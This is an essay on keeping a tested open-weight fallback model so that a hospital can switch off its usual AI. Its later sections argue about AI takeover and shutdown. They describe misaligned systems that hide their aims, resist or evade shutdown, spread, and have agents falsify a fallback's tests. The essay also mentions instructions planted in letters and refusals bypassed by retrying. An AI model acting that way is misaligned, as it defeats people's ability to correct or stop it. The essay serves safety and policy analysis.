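| Read the developer's account of training and any outside tests | Known relatives and known weaknesses | Distillation that the developer has not disclosed |
| Run the exact file on letters that doctors have ranked, with the hospital's own instructions and in every language it receives | How often the model makes ordinary mistakes | Rare triggers |
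| Compare its mistakes with those of the usual model | How far the two fail together | Shared faults that the test letters do not bring out |
| Include test letters that contain irrelevant instructions | Whether text in a letter can easily divert the model | Cleverer attempts |
| Run the weights under two inference programs | Faults in one program | Faults in the weights or in both programs |
| Block outgoing traffic and limit what the model can change | The harm that a bad model could do is smaller | Wrong rankings |
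| Mix letters with known rankings into each day's post | Errors that appear or increase later | Errors on kinds of letter that are not in the mix |

None of these checks proves that a model is safe. Limiting what the model can do gives the strongest assurance, because it works even against faults that nobody has found. A triage model with no internet connection and only three permitted answers can still delay a patient's appointment, so doctors need to keep checking samples of its work.

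The technical checks take a few days of an engineer's time. The doctors' rankings cost more. At a minute a letter, doctors would need about 31 hours to rank the 1,850 letters required to compare the two models' mistakes, but the hospital can reuse the letters for every later version of the fallback.

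## Switching over and keeping the fallback ready

Even after a fallback has passed its checks, the hospital has to switch to it during an ordinary working day, while letters keep arriving. The hospital can set the order of steps in advance. Staff detect the failure, a named person decides whether to switch, and someone stops the old model. The fallback then starts on part of the work, and people check its output before the hospital increases or reduces its share.

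### From the first alarm to full service

A decline in quality is harder to notice than an outage. *The Model API Is Tier 0 Now*, an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, describes how three infrastructure faults lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 while the service kept responding normally. The hospital's staff would detect a large drop at once by checking the model's results on the fifty daily letters with known rankings. If the usual model misplaces 5% of letters, staff expect two or three errors among the fifty, so fifteen would clearly indicate a problem. If the error rate rose from 5% to 10%, staff would need most of a week to tell the change from bad luck.

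Engineers can establish that a service is down, but whether to stop a triage model that still returns plausible rankings is a question about patients. The person responsible for the function, here the doctor in charge of referrals, should therefore have the authority to decide. The blog post recommends that this person also agree to the lowest acceptable quality beforehand, because during an incident all the pressure is to keep something running. A sensible refinement is to let either the doctor or the duty engineer stop the model alone, but require both to restart it. A false alarm would then leave the hospital on its fallback for some hours.

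Overnight jobs and forgotten scripts may still send work to the old model after staff change the model name in the triage software, so an engineer should also cancel the hospital's access keys. If the old model ran an agent, staff also need a list of its half-finished tasks, or the fallback may reorder medicines that the agent has already ordered.

The fallback should start with the fifty known letters and then take one clinic's mail. Less important uses have to be switched off by then. According to the blog post, teams that can't switch off minor features often find that all the traffic reaches the replacement at once and overloads it.

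For each later extension, the hospital can adapt a rule for prompt changes from *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026). The system in that paper keeps the last version that worked and returns to it if results fall by more than a set amount or too many outputs are unusable. In a switchover, the old model is off, so the last version that worked may be a nurse with a list of warning signs.

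### What does not carry over

Prompts are the instructions that the hospital's software sends with each letter, and engineers usually refine them by trial and error on one model. In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well a prompt refined for one model works on another. On a set of programming problems, the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B scored 79.5% with the best prompt they found for it, but 68.7% with the best prompt for GPT-5.

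Other studies found smaller losses. Venkataraman and colleagues at Amazon had models extract product details from catalogue entries. A standard text prompt scored 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than one that a person or program had adapted to the model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports an average drop of 1.4% when models answered logic questions with a prompt tuned for a different model, and about 90% of answers stayed the same. A borrowed prompt sometimes helps. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 17.6% of puzzles with a prompt tuned on a weaker model, up from 14.5%.

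These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different baselines. *PromptBridge* compares a reused prompt with the best one for the new model, whereas *Surrogate Fidelity* compares it with the new model's ordinary performance. A hospital that reuses its old prompt may lose little and still miss a large improvement. *PromptBridge* also introduces a tool for translating prompts, so its researchers had reason to look for cases where the gap was large.

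After a switch, the fallback model is more likely to get the output format wrong than to misunderstand the task. Venkataraman and colleagues found that task descriptions transferred reliably between models, but formatting rules had to be changed for each one. If the triage queue expects the single word "urgent" and the fallback writes a polite sentence containing it, the letter may not be routed to anyone. The software should reject any answer outside the permitted labels and pass the letter to a person.

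Switching models can hurt agents more, because they depend on a program that gives the model its instructions and tools and runs its steps in a loop. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested small open-weight models on seven routine business tasks. They started with a general-purpose program of this kind that worked well with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then let an automated optimiser adapt it to each small model.

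| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 26B, unadapted | Gemma 4 26B, adapted | Qwen3-Coder 30B, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing attendance records | 96.5% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 73.7% |
| Approving budget requests | 97.3% | 75.0% | 98.3% | 79.3% |
| Sending stock alerts | 86.7% | 5.0% | 58.9% | 96.7% |
| Managing a shopping website | 76.7% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 24.4% |
| Restructuring code | 86.1% | 32.2% | 65.0% | 62.2% |
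| Average of all seven | 89.7% | 31.4% | 80.2% | 74.8% |

For budget requests, the adapted program gave Gemma a fixed plan and fewer tools, and blocked it from sending the same message to the same person twice. Part of the original drop came from Gemma being a weaker model, but the recovery from 31.4% to 80.2% suggests that much of it came from the software. The comparison favors Gemma somewhat, since Gemini never got an adapted program.

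Yang and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to find the changes, with a budget of $20 per run and three runs for each task and model. A hospital should do this work while it still has a strong model it trusts. It should also have an engineer review the result, because if that model later turns out to be compromised, its code will already be in the fallback. The changes did not transfer cleanly between small models, so each new fallback model needs its own.

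Some models adjust to a different agent program better than others. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) ran the same models in four agent programs. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92% of tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code but 70% in OpenAI's Codex, while the open-weight GLM-5.1 varied by less than one percentage point. In *MemoHarness* (2026), an agent program tuned on GPT-5.3-Codex improved the results of all six other models tested, and GLM-5 gained the most, at 23 points. The hospital should therefore try the fallback in its existing program before paying for a new one.

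Switching models in the middle of a conversation can also change how well the second model performs. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested 72 pairings of nine models, with one model writing the early replies and another writing the last. On a test of following several instructions at once, success rates ranged from 8 points lower to 13 points higher than when the second model wrote every reply. The difference was statistically significant for 18 pairings, while chance alone would produce three or four. Most of the gains came when a strong model's tidy early replies gave a weaker model a good pattern to follow. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) found smaller shifts in compliance with instructions, of 2.5 and 3.3 points, for two of three pairs of open-weight models.

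In the NatWest study's other test, models answered questions about a passage that stayed in the conversation. The second model sometimes repeated the first model's earlier answers instead of using the passage. This hardly matters after an outage, but when the first model is no longer trusted, its mistakes can carry over into the fallback's answers, so staff should start new conversations from the original documents. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations through a candidate model before any switch to see which conversations go wrong.

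A fine-tuned proprietary model stays with its provider, but the hospital can keep the doctor-checked examples it used for training and fine-tune the fallback on them in advance. The hospital also has to supply its own safety filters. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators it treats the inputs, outputs and proposed actions of the open models it uses as untrusted and places several overlapping guardrails around them.

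In *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, an IBM Institute for Business Value survey of 1,000 executives conducted between February and April 2026, 71% said switching their main AI supplier or model would be difficult. Replacing a core model would require major disentangling or a complete rebuild, 57% thought, and 56% said moving core AI systems to another supplier would take at least six months. Among those who had switched or tried to in the previous two years, 75% called it difficult. IBM sells products it markets as making switching easier, and most of these answers are expectations. They also concern a full, permanent move, while a fallback only has to carry a few functions at a minimum level.

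### When the fallback is too weak for the whole job

The simplest remedy is to narrow the task. A model that confuses "soon" with "routine" may still recognise urgent letters, so the hospital can use it only to flag those and leave the rest in order of arrival. Allowing more time for reasoning also helps where the time limit permits. Summaries, for example, can wait until the evening, when the machine can run the model for longer on each one.

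Stored answers work for questions that recur, such as where to park before an operation. The blog post advises reusing an answer only when the new question closely matches the old one, and giving each answer an expiry date so that patients don't get last year's rules. Stored answers don't work for triage, because every letter is new. Triage could instead use the older software that the model replaced, if it has been kept.

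Human review seems the obvious safeguard, but it saves time only if checking is much quicker than doing the work. Suppose a pharmacist takes ten minutes to assess the stock of a medicine and four minutes to check a model's assessment. If the model is right 59% of the time, each case takes

4 + 0.41 × 10 = 8.1 minutes

on average, so the pharmacist saves less than a fifth of the time. At 97%, it would take 4.3 minutes. Reviewers also miss things. One who catches nine errors in ten would let about four through in every hundred cases from the weaker model.

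The last option is to stop and tell people how to do the work without AI. The blog post suggests this is probably right for anything involving health, money or legal risk. That seems too broad for a hospital, where leaving letters unread is also dangerous. If the fallback meets the minimum service level with a nurse checking samples of its output, using it is safer than stopping.

### The test that decides beforehand

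Each function needs its own test set and a pass mark that the responsible person signs before seeing any results. For triage, the fallback must miss none of the 300 urgent letters. If an engineer adjusts the prompt until the model passes, that shows only that the prompt works on those letters. Yang and colleagues avoided this by using 20% of their cases to find improvements, another 20% to choose among them, and the remaining 60% for the final score. The hospital can likewise keep its 300 letters from whoever writes the prompts and give that person other letters to practise on.

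The test has to run on the actual fallback machine. A rented copy of the same model may use different compression, settings or software, and testing it can't show whether the hospital's workstation is too slow at the busiest hour. Passing results also become outdated, because a clinic may introduce a new referral form, an update may change how the program formats requests, or the only engineer who knows the administrator's password may leave. Running the fifty known letters through the fallback every week would catch most such faults. The hospital should repeat the full test after every change to the model, prompt or software, and every few months even if nothing has changed.

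A drill also tests the staff. The hospital can block one clinic's access to its usual model on a quiet morning, without telling staff the exact hour, and measure how long each step takes. According to the blog post, which gives one engineer's impression, organisations with mature plans rehearse the loss of critical systems once or twice a year, but almost nobody does so for AI models. IBM's report also recommends failover drills but gives no results from any.

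### Thirty days without the usual model

Suppose the provider warns at nine on a Monday morning that an intruder may have altered the hospital's model a month ago. The model ranks letters and also runs an agent that watches medicine stocks and places orders. The fallback is a Gemma model on a workstation. In the latest tests, it missed none of the 300 urgent letters, but it got only 35 of 60 old stock cases right, below the pass mark of 57. That result is close to Gemma's score for stock alerts in the table above.

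| Time | Letter triage (passed) | Medicine orders (failed) |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The warning arrives | The warning arrives |
| 10:00 | The duty engineer reads it and calls the doctor in charge | The engineer calls the chief pharmacist |
| 11:00 | The doctor stops the model | The pharmacist stops the agent and lists its unfinished orders |
| 11:30 | The fallback ranks the fifty known letters as expected, then starts on the 500 that have arrived since 9:00 | Staff return to fixed reorder levels and count the most critical medicines by hand |
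| 12:00 | The backlog is gone, and nurses begin checking one routine letter in ten | Manual work continues |
| Days 2–4 | The fallback reranks the past month's 60,000 letters between new ones, and doctors start reading those on which the models disagree | Pharmacists review the orders that the agent placed in the past month |
| Day 7 | Nurses have found no missed urgent letter, so they check one in twenty and summaries return overnight | An engineer adapts the agent program to a second open-weight model, with help from another provider's model |
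| Day 14 | The fallback passes the full test again after a software update | The second model gets 58 of 60 cases right and begins to propose orders, which a pharmacist approves |
| Day 30 | The provider's repaired model ranks letters alongside the fallback, and the doctor and engineer decide whether to go back | A pharmacist still approves every order |

Triage resumes an hour before the four-hour limit. Patients from the previous month depend on the recheck, which needs about 50 hours of computing and can run in the workstation's spare time over two to three days. We again assume that each model misplaces 5% of letters and that the fallback repeats 40% of the suspect model's errors. If both models choose the same wrong label for the repeated errors, they disagree on about 3,600 letters. Doctors can read these in 60 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for all of the month's letters, but they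 won't find the 1,200 errors that both models made.

The second model's success on day 14 is plausible, because Qwen3-Coder got 58 of 60 answers right (96.7%) on stock alerts in Yang and colleagues' tests. With only 60 answers, the true rate could be as low as 88%, so the pharmacist still approves orders. The hospital would have saved two weeks by testing both models before the emergency.

### Replacing Claude in the American government

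In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The State Department moved its internal chatbot from Claude to GPT-4.1 "for now", and the health department pointed its staff to ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*. GPT-4.1 was then almost a year old, so the State Department apparently accepted an older model in order to switch quickly. The military, which had built Claude into many of its systems, got six months to phase it out (Fortune, 2026).

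Lockheed Martin, a military contractor, expected little disruption because it did not depend on a single supplier for any part of its work, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). These reports come from the first days of the change, which is too early to show whether anyone's work got worse. All the replacements named were also proprietary.

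An expert quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* expected staff to keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes while its successor made different ones. The hospital can reduce this risk by giving nurses a page of example mistakes the fallback made in testing.

### How a stored model ages

A model stored on the hospital's disks does not get worse, but its knowledge becomes outdated as new medicines appear and clinics revise their referral rules. For triage, staff can put such changes into the prompt, so an old model may remain useful for years. A model used for cyber defence becomes outdated much faster because attackers get new models. The next generation of accelerators may also not run the old inference software. The hospital should test new open-weight models once or twice a year and keep the old one until a replacement passes.

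That plan works only if developers keep publishing, and many of the most capable open-weight models come from China. Uren describes a November 2026 report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. In August, 60% of the tokens that American users requested through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warned that the real dependence could be much greater, since these figures leave out self-hosted models. They found little specific evidence of danger in the models. Uren calls that part of the report "a bit handwavy" and thinks the bigger risk is that American companies will fail to compete with Chinese ones on price.

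The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so nobody can plan around the next one. It adds that the leading laboratories don't release even their older flagship models, partly because they fear distillation. The open models from Google and OpenAI are separate and smaller. Amazon has since added to the American supply with Ergo, while the Chinese supply has become less certain because Alibaba has kept its newest top model closed and Z.ai delayed releasing its weights over security concerns.

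Licences can change from one version to the next. A hospital should store the licence text and the date of download with each model, so it can later prove which terms it accepted.

### Proposals to restrict open weights

In July 2026, while officials in Washington worried about Kimi K3, 25 companies and other organisations signed an open letter against early restrictions on open-weight models. The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans* describes the arguments on both sides. Supporters of limits fear misuse and point out that widely available models are hard to control. The signatories replied that a ban would push innovation abroad, and that open models help small companies compete, let outsiders look for flaws and avoid single points of failure. Both camps have commercial interests, since Nvidia and Dell sell hardware to people who run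 their own models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which did not sign, mainly sell access to closed ones.

Avoiding single points of failure is a good reason to keep a fallback, but it does not address the fear of misuse. A model that can find security holes for a hospital can also find them for a criminal. This conflict barely arises for letter triage, because a small model is enough. It is harder to resolve for cyber defence, where a useful fallback may be the kind of model that a government wants to keep off the internet.

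The Manhattan Institute proposes giving AI companies the antitrust protection they want for cooperating on security if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. The institute concedes that only a narrow range of models would be both good enough to compete with China's and safe enough to publish. The schedule would be the most useful part of the proposal for someone maintaining a fallback.

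Several bills could reduce the supply of open-weight models instead. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that copy American models through improper queries, and consider sanctions against them. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* names DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as possible targets. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep the ability to shut their models down, and would fine them up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order. If lawmakers applied that duty to published weights, which nobody can recall, large companies would probably stop publishing them.

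In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most restrictive of these bills. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it would require government permission to develop or distribute certain advanced models. It would also let a new department order dangerous systems modified or disabled. Any of these bills not passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it still unclear what they will do about AI.

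If a hospital already holds a copy of its triage model, a ban on new releases would leave that model working as before. The harm would grow slowly, starting in cyber defence. Trade sanctions against the model's developer could cut off updates and paid support. They might also affect the copy the hospital had already downloaded, depending on their wording, so the hospital would need to ask a lawyer before relying on it.

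A ban on use would apply immediately, even to copies that users already have. The proposal to exclude Chinese models from federal systems is one such ban, and the power to make a system inoperative could have the same effect. A public hospital therefore needs a second model from a developer in another country, and has to test both models on the 300 letters.

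## What a working fallback changes in the argument about AI takeover

A hospital with a tested fallback can switch off its usual model for a month. If banks, power companies and ministries could do the same, a government that distrusted a widely used AI system would find it much easier to shut that system down. This matters to people who study *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain control over society and people cannot take it back. Some worry that a society that cannot do without an AI system has already given that system part of the power it would need to take over.

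### From dependence to takeover

The argument concerns *misaligned* systems, which pursue aims that their developers and users did not intend. It has five steps:

1. Society comes to rely on AI systems for essential functions such as payments, medical care and cyber defence.
2. Switching off a system that performs many of these functions then causes serious harm within hours or days.
3. The people who would suffer that harm delay or oppose a shutdown, even when there is some evidence that the system is misaligned.
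4. A misaligned system that nobody is willing to switch off can keep its position without hiding, copying itself elsewhere or defending its servers.
5. A misaligned system therefore needs less power to take control of a society that depends on it than of one that does not.

The conclusion is only a comparison. Dependence on an AI system would not by itself cause a takeover, because the system would also need harmful aims and some ability to pursue them.

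This numbered version is a reconstruction, but its middle steps follow *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that grew out of a meeting with British Foreign Office officials. The essay describes six properties that make a system hard to switch off. A system may gain power too fast for people to react, conceal its harmful aims, have no single point of failure, defend itself, or spread. The remaining property is dependence. Shutting down a system that people depend on damages other things they value, which gives them a reason to resist the shutdown. The author expected this kind of damage to become an obstacle sooner than the other properties, and thought emotional attachment to AI systems might matter as much as economic need.

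The LessWrong version of the essay, *Un-unpluggability*, adds that dependence is a relation between a system and society, and need not result from the system's own abilities. This supports step 4. A system needs skill to defend its servers, but it can become indispensable simply because thousands of managers buy it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales counts money and control over widely useful technologies as power because they serve many different goals. By that definition, an AI system that controlled a country's payments would already hold considerable power, whatever its aims.

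A simple rule shows how dependence affects the decision to shut a system down. Let p be the probability that the system is misaligned, D the harm it would then do if left running, q the chance that a shutdown would prevent this harm, and C the harm from the shutdown itself. A shutdown is worthwhile if

p × q × D > C, which means p > C ÷ (q × D).

Suppose a hospital suspects that its AI model will seriously harm 200 patients, and switching the model off would certainly prevent this. If a shutdown without a replacement would seriously harm 40 patients, the hospital should switch the model off only if the probability that the suspicion is correct is above 20%. If a fallback reduces the number harmed by the shutdown to 4, a probability above 2% is enough.

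D would be so large in a takeover that the rule would justify even a very disruptive shutdown when the probability of takeover is tiny. Dependence can still prevent the shutdown, because people don't always decide by such a rule. The danger is uncertain and disputed, while the disruption is immediate and affects patients, customers and voters who will complain.

### Losing influence without a takeover

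In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that does not require any AI system to seize power. People influence economies and governments through votes and purchases, and because companies and states need their work. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces human labour and thinking, and a series of small improvements in AI could be enough to cause this. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, also distinguishes them from older accounts in which AI systems rapidly take control.

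A fallback does little to prevent this slow loss of human influence. A hospital that moves letter triage from a rented model to one in its basement needs no more clerks than before. A reliable fallback may even speed up the loss, because managers who no longer fear an outage can hand more work to AI. Keeping people in practice, for example by having nurses sort letters by hand from time to time, is the part of the plan that preserves some human influence.

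Slow loss can also make a sudden catastrophe more likely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how small disruptions can accumulate and weaken society until a critical event triggers a disaster. A hospital that has laid off its clerks, for example, has one fewer way to cope when its model has to stop.

### The reply from substitutes

A sceptic can accept that society relies on AI for essential functions and still deny that switching off a particular system must cause serious harm. People depend on a particular system only if nothing else can take over its functions in time. Patients need the urgent letters to be found, but it doesn't matter to them which model finds them. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many developers switched to an older Claude model and kept working as usual.

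The substitute only has to keep essential functions above their minimum service level for some weeks, while investigators examine the suspect system and organisations arrange a permanent replacement. If it can do that, fewer people have a reason to resist a shutdown, and a misaligned system gains little protection from being useful. Rehearsals also help, because officials who have seen hospitals manage for a month without their usual model are less likely to believe that switching it off would be a disaster, even if the model's output includes that claim.

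This version of the reply is also a reconstruction. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) recommends that infrastructure operators preserve ways to restore service without AI in case their AI systems become untrustworthy. Jackson has manual and older methods in mind rather than a second AI model, and deliberately sets aside the most extreme scenarios. *Can't we just unplug it?* suggests planning ahead to reduce the harm from shutting down a dangerous system, but doesn't mention open-weight models.

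The reply describes what a prepared society could do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about superintelligent AI, objects to this style of reasoning. Its *Takeover Not Required* argues that one can almost always construct a plausible story in which things go well, and that it is better to ask what will happen if the world continues as it is. The reply is weak by that test today, because few organisations seem to rehearse losing their AI models.

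### What a shutdown would cost

The harm from a shutdown depends on which functions fail and for how long. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, examines extreme measures against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity, including shutting down the internet. Without preparation, this would cause "massive economic harm" and significant harm to people's well-being, because industrial controls, finance, public safety and traffic systems all rely on the network. The paper does not put a figure on the damage.

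A local fallback would reduce only the part of the damage that comes from losing AI.

| What stops | What local open-weight models could still do | What they could not replace |
|---|---|---|
| One proprietary model | Essential work, though another proprietary model would often do it better | Very little |
| All proprietary models, while data centres keep running | Essential work, with help from hosted open-weight models | The hardest agent tasks |
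| The large cloud data centres | Some of the essential work, perhaps a third on very uncertain assumptions | Records and other software stored in those data centres |
| The internet | Work on documents already in the building | Incoming referrals and online payments |
| Electricity and electronics across a region | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |

During an internet shutdown, the hospital's workstation could rank the letters already on its server, but new ones would have to come by courier. Preparing for such a shutdown therefore means arranging other ways to communicate and make payments, as well as downloading a model.

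A fallback also can't make a shutdown succeed. The internet's address system depends on root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States, so closing it is one of the more practical ways to disrupt the network. But other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. A capable AI could avoid the problem by using numerical addresses directly. Vermeer adds that even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet. In the rule above, a fallback lowers C but leaves q unchanged.

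Vermeer also considers the option of detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and buildings would still shield many of the machines inside. The pulses could also cripple both the power grid and the hospital's fallback.

A fallback is most useful for smaller measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre. Even these can affect more than the suspect system. Jackson points out that when many customers share a data centre, operators may be unable to tell whose AI is causing trouble. They might have to switch off the entire building, including any open-weight models hosted there, so hospitals with their own hardware would be better protected. Jackson recommends that operators develop ways to stop one customer's system without stopping the others.

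### If the suspect system is stronger than its replacements

The best open-weight models trail proprietary ones by about half a year, so the suspect system may be more capable than any model left to replace it. This hardly matters for many essential functions, such as recognising that a letter is about a suspected tumour, because the existence of a more capable model doesn't make the task harder. Cyber defence is an exception, because the suspect system might still be running somewhere and attacking a hospital's network.

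How much this weakens the reply depends on whether people can still stop the system. If the system can survive any shutdown attempt, the reply fails, because it no longer matters whether people can manage without the system. But such a system would keep running whether or not people depended on it, so the argument from dependence adds little in that case either. Dependence matters most when a system could do great harm if left running but people could still switch it off. For such systems, the objection limits the reply to functions that a weaker model can perform.

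Defenders may have more hardware than a rogue AI. Vermeer notes that a rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines, while an AI built to hunt it could use whole data centres. The idea is speculative, and the restrictions that keep the hunting AI under human control might also make it too weak to win. Defenders would face the same trade-off if they gave an open-weight model wide powers in an emergency.

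### If the replacements share its faults

Models often make the same mistakes, especially if they are related. If the hospital's fallback misplaces many of the same letters as the suspect model, a shutdown disrupts the hospital more than planned, but those mistakes don't help either model take control. A shared harmful aim would be more serious. If the suspect system acquired its aim from data or training methods that most developers use, its replacement might have the same aim, in which case switching would achieve nothing.

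Even then, the replacement could act on its aim only within the limits the hospital had set. A triage model with no outside connection could not coordinate with copies elsewhere, but an agent with an administrator's password might. A shared aim only weakens the reply for narrow functions, but it defeats the reply for agents with such broad powers unless people or older software can take over the work. Jackson's manual methods, such as a nurse's list of warning signs, do not depend on anything learned from Claude, which is a good reason to keep them alongside a second model.

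### If people notice or decide too late

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise that tested how officials might respond to a rogue AI. Fifty people, about a third of them current or former government officials, played the US president's senior security advisers. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

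The participants struggled to choose a response because the options conflicted. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese aggression, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They did not know which systems to shut down, whether a wide shutdown was possible or how much it would disrupt society. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI once it had spread so far. RAND wrote the scenario, so the exercise is not evidence of how likely such an attack is, but it does show what officials would need to know.

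A fallback would have given officials something useful to do before they knew who the attacker was. They were already looking for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Moving hospitals and banks to local models for a week could be another such measure, because it doesn't require accusing anyone and is fairly easy to reverse. It would also lower C, so officials could probably justify a shutdown sooner.

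A fallback helps prevent a takeover only if there is some evidence of danger while a shutdown would still work. If a misaligned system behaves well until nobody can stop it, the risk appears close to zero and the fallback stays unused. *Can't we just unplug it?* treats hidden aims and rapid growth as separate obstacles, either of which could be enough to prevent a shutdown. It also argues that watching a system's behaviour cannot guarantee what it will do later. The fallback therefore doesn't help if people notice the danger too late. If they notice in time but decide slowly, it is less useful but still helps as long as a shutdown would work.

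Scheduled switchovers could help a little, because they don't depend on anyone becoming suspicious. A hospital that ran on its fallback for one week every three months might notice that a certain kind of error disappeared during that week. It would also learn how long it could manage on the fallback. Work that can wait a week may become essential by the third month, so a shutdown does more harm if the investigation takes longer than expected.

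### If the suspect system can reach the fallback

Many participants in the RAND exercise thought that critical infrastructure might already be fatally compromised. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and those in one run also asked for communications that the rogue AI could not have reached. The hospital's fallback could also be compromised before it is needed. If the suspect system runs agents that have administrators' passwords, those agents could change the fallback's software or falsify its test results long in advance. Agents might even alter the model before the hospital downloads it, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, in July 2026.

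The hospital can keep an offline copy, use separate passwords for the fallback, and never let the usual model's agents reach that machine. Some participants in the exercise thought shutdown switches would need to be physical, since a compromised system might ignore a command.

Using the fallback machine every day connects it to the systems it may have to replace, so it is no longer separate from them. A hospital that can afford two machines could use one daily and keep the other disconnected except during tests.

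This objection can defeat the reply if the fallback shares a network and administrator accounts with the suspect system. A well-separated fallback keeps most of its value, but it still has to use patient records that the suspect system may have altered. The hospital can largely control this problem, unlike the other three.

### Whether open release adds more danger than it removes

Criminals can also use the open-weight models that make a fallback possible, and the developers cannot ban those users or withdraw the models. UK AISI weighs this against the benefits of private copies and adds that some safety research requires access to the weights. It concludes that publishing models with dangerous capabilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse.

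Built-in safeguards offer limited protection. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training. When UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Misuse can also be cheap. A long attempt to attack a simulated network cost an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, which got further.

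Open release also makes a misaligned model harder to shut down. A developer can stop serving a proprietary model, but an open-weight model stays in use until everyone who has a copy decides to stop, and some will refuse. An open-weight fallback therefore makes the proprietary model easier to switch off by relying on a model that nobody can switch off everywhere. The risk is small with a triage model in a hospital basement, but it grows as open-weight models become better at long agent tasks.

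Supporters of open release reply that concentrating AI in a few companies is dangerous too. Their open letter of July 2026 started with 25 signatures. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that OpenAI and Google soon added their names, and that a later version had 77 signatories. Anthropic and Amazon had still not signed, although Amazon published Ergo in December.

The supporters' point about concentration also applies to takeover. If three proprietary systems do most of a country's AI work, each is hard to replace, and a misaligned one has more influence than it would among twenty competitors. A company that deliberately misuses its own system would also have more influence. However, with twenty competitors there are more systems that could be misaligned, and nobody can monitor every private copy of the open-weight ones.

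Both sides would have less to fear if society could withstand attacks by AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* argues that if defenders could stop a superintelligent AI whenever it tried to do harm, even open-source AI would no longer threaten humanity's survival. Fallbacks would be a small part of such a defence, because they could keep hospitals and banks working during an attack but would not stop the attacker.

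Each new open-weight model also changes the balance between benefit and danger. Once hospitals have one that reliably finds urgent letters, a more capable model adds little to that fallback but may add a lot to what criminals can do. In cyber security, UK AISI regards the lag between proprietary and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, because defenders with access to the best proprietary models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A hospital's security team would therefore want the lag to be long while it repairs its systems, even though a shorter lag would be better if the hospital ever had to rely on the fallback.

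*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes using a rigorous risk assessment to decide how openly to release each model, and finds that developers and governments have no commonly adopted standards for doing so. Assessors could also consider a model's value as a fallback, based on which essential functions it could perform that older published models cannot. If cyber defence were the only such function, the developer could give the weights to vetted hospitals, banks and infrastructure operators instead of publishing them. This would reduce misuse at first, but a single leak would make the model available to everyone, and clinics too small to pass the vetting would have to use older models.
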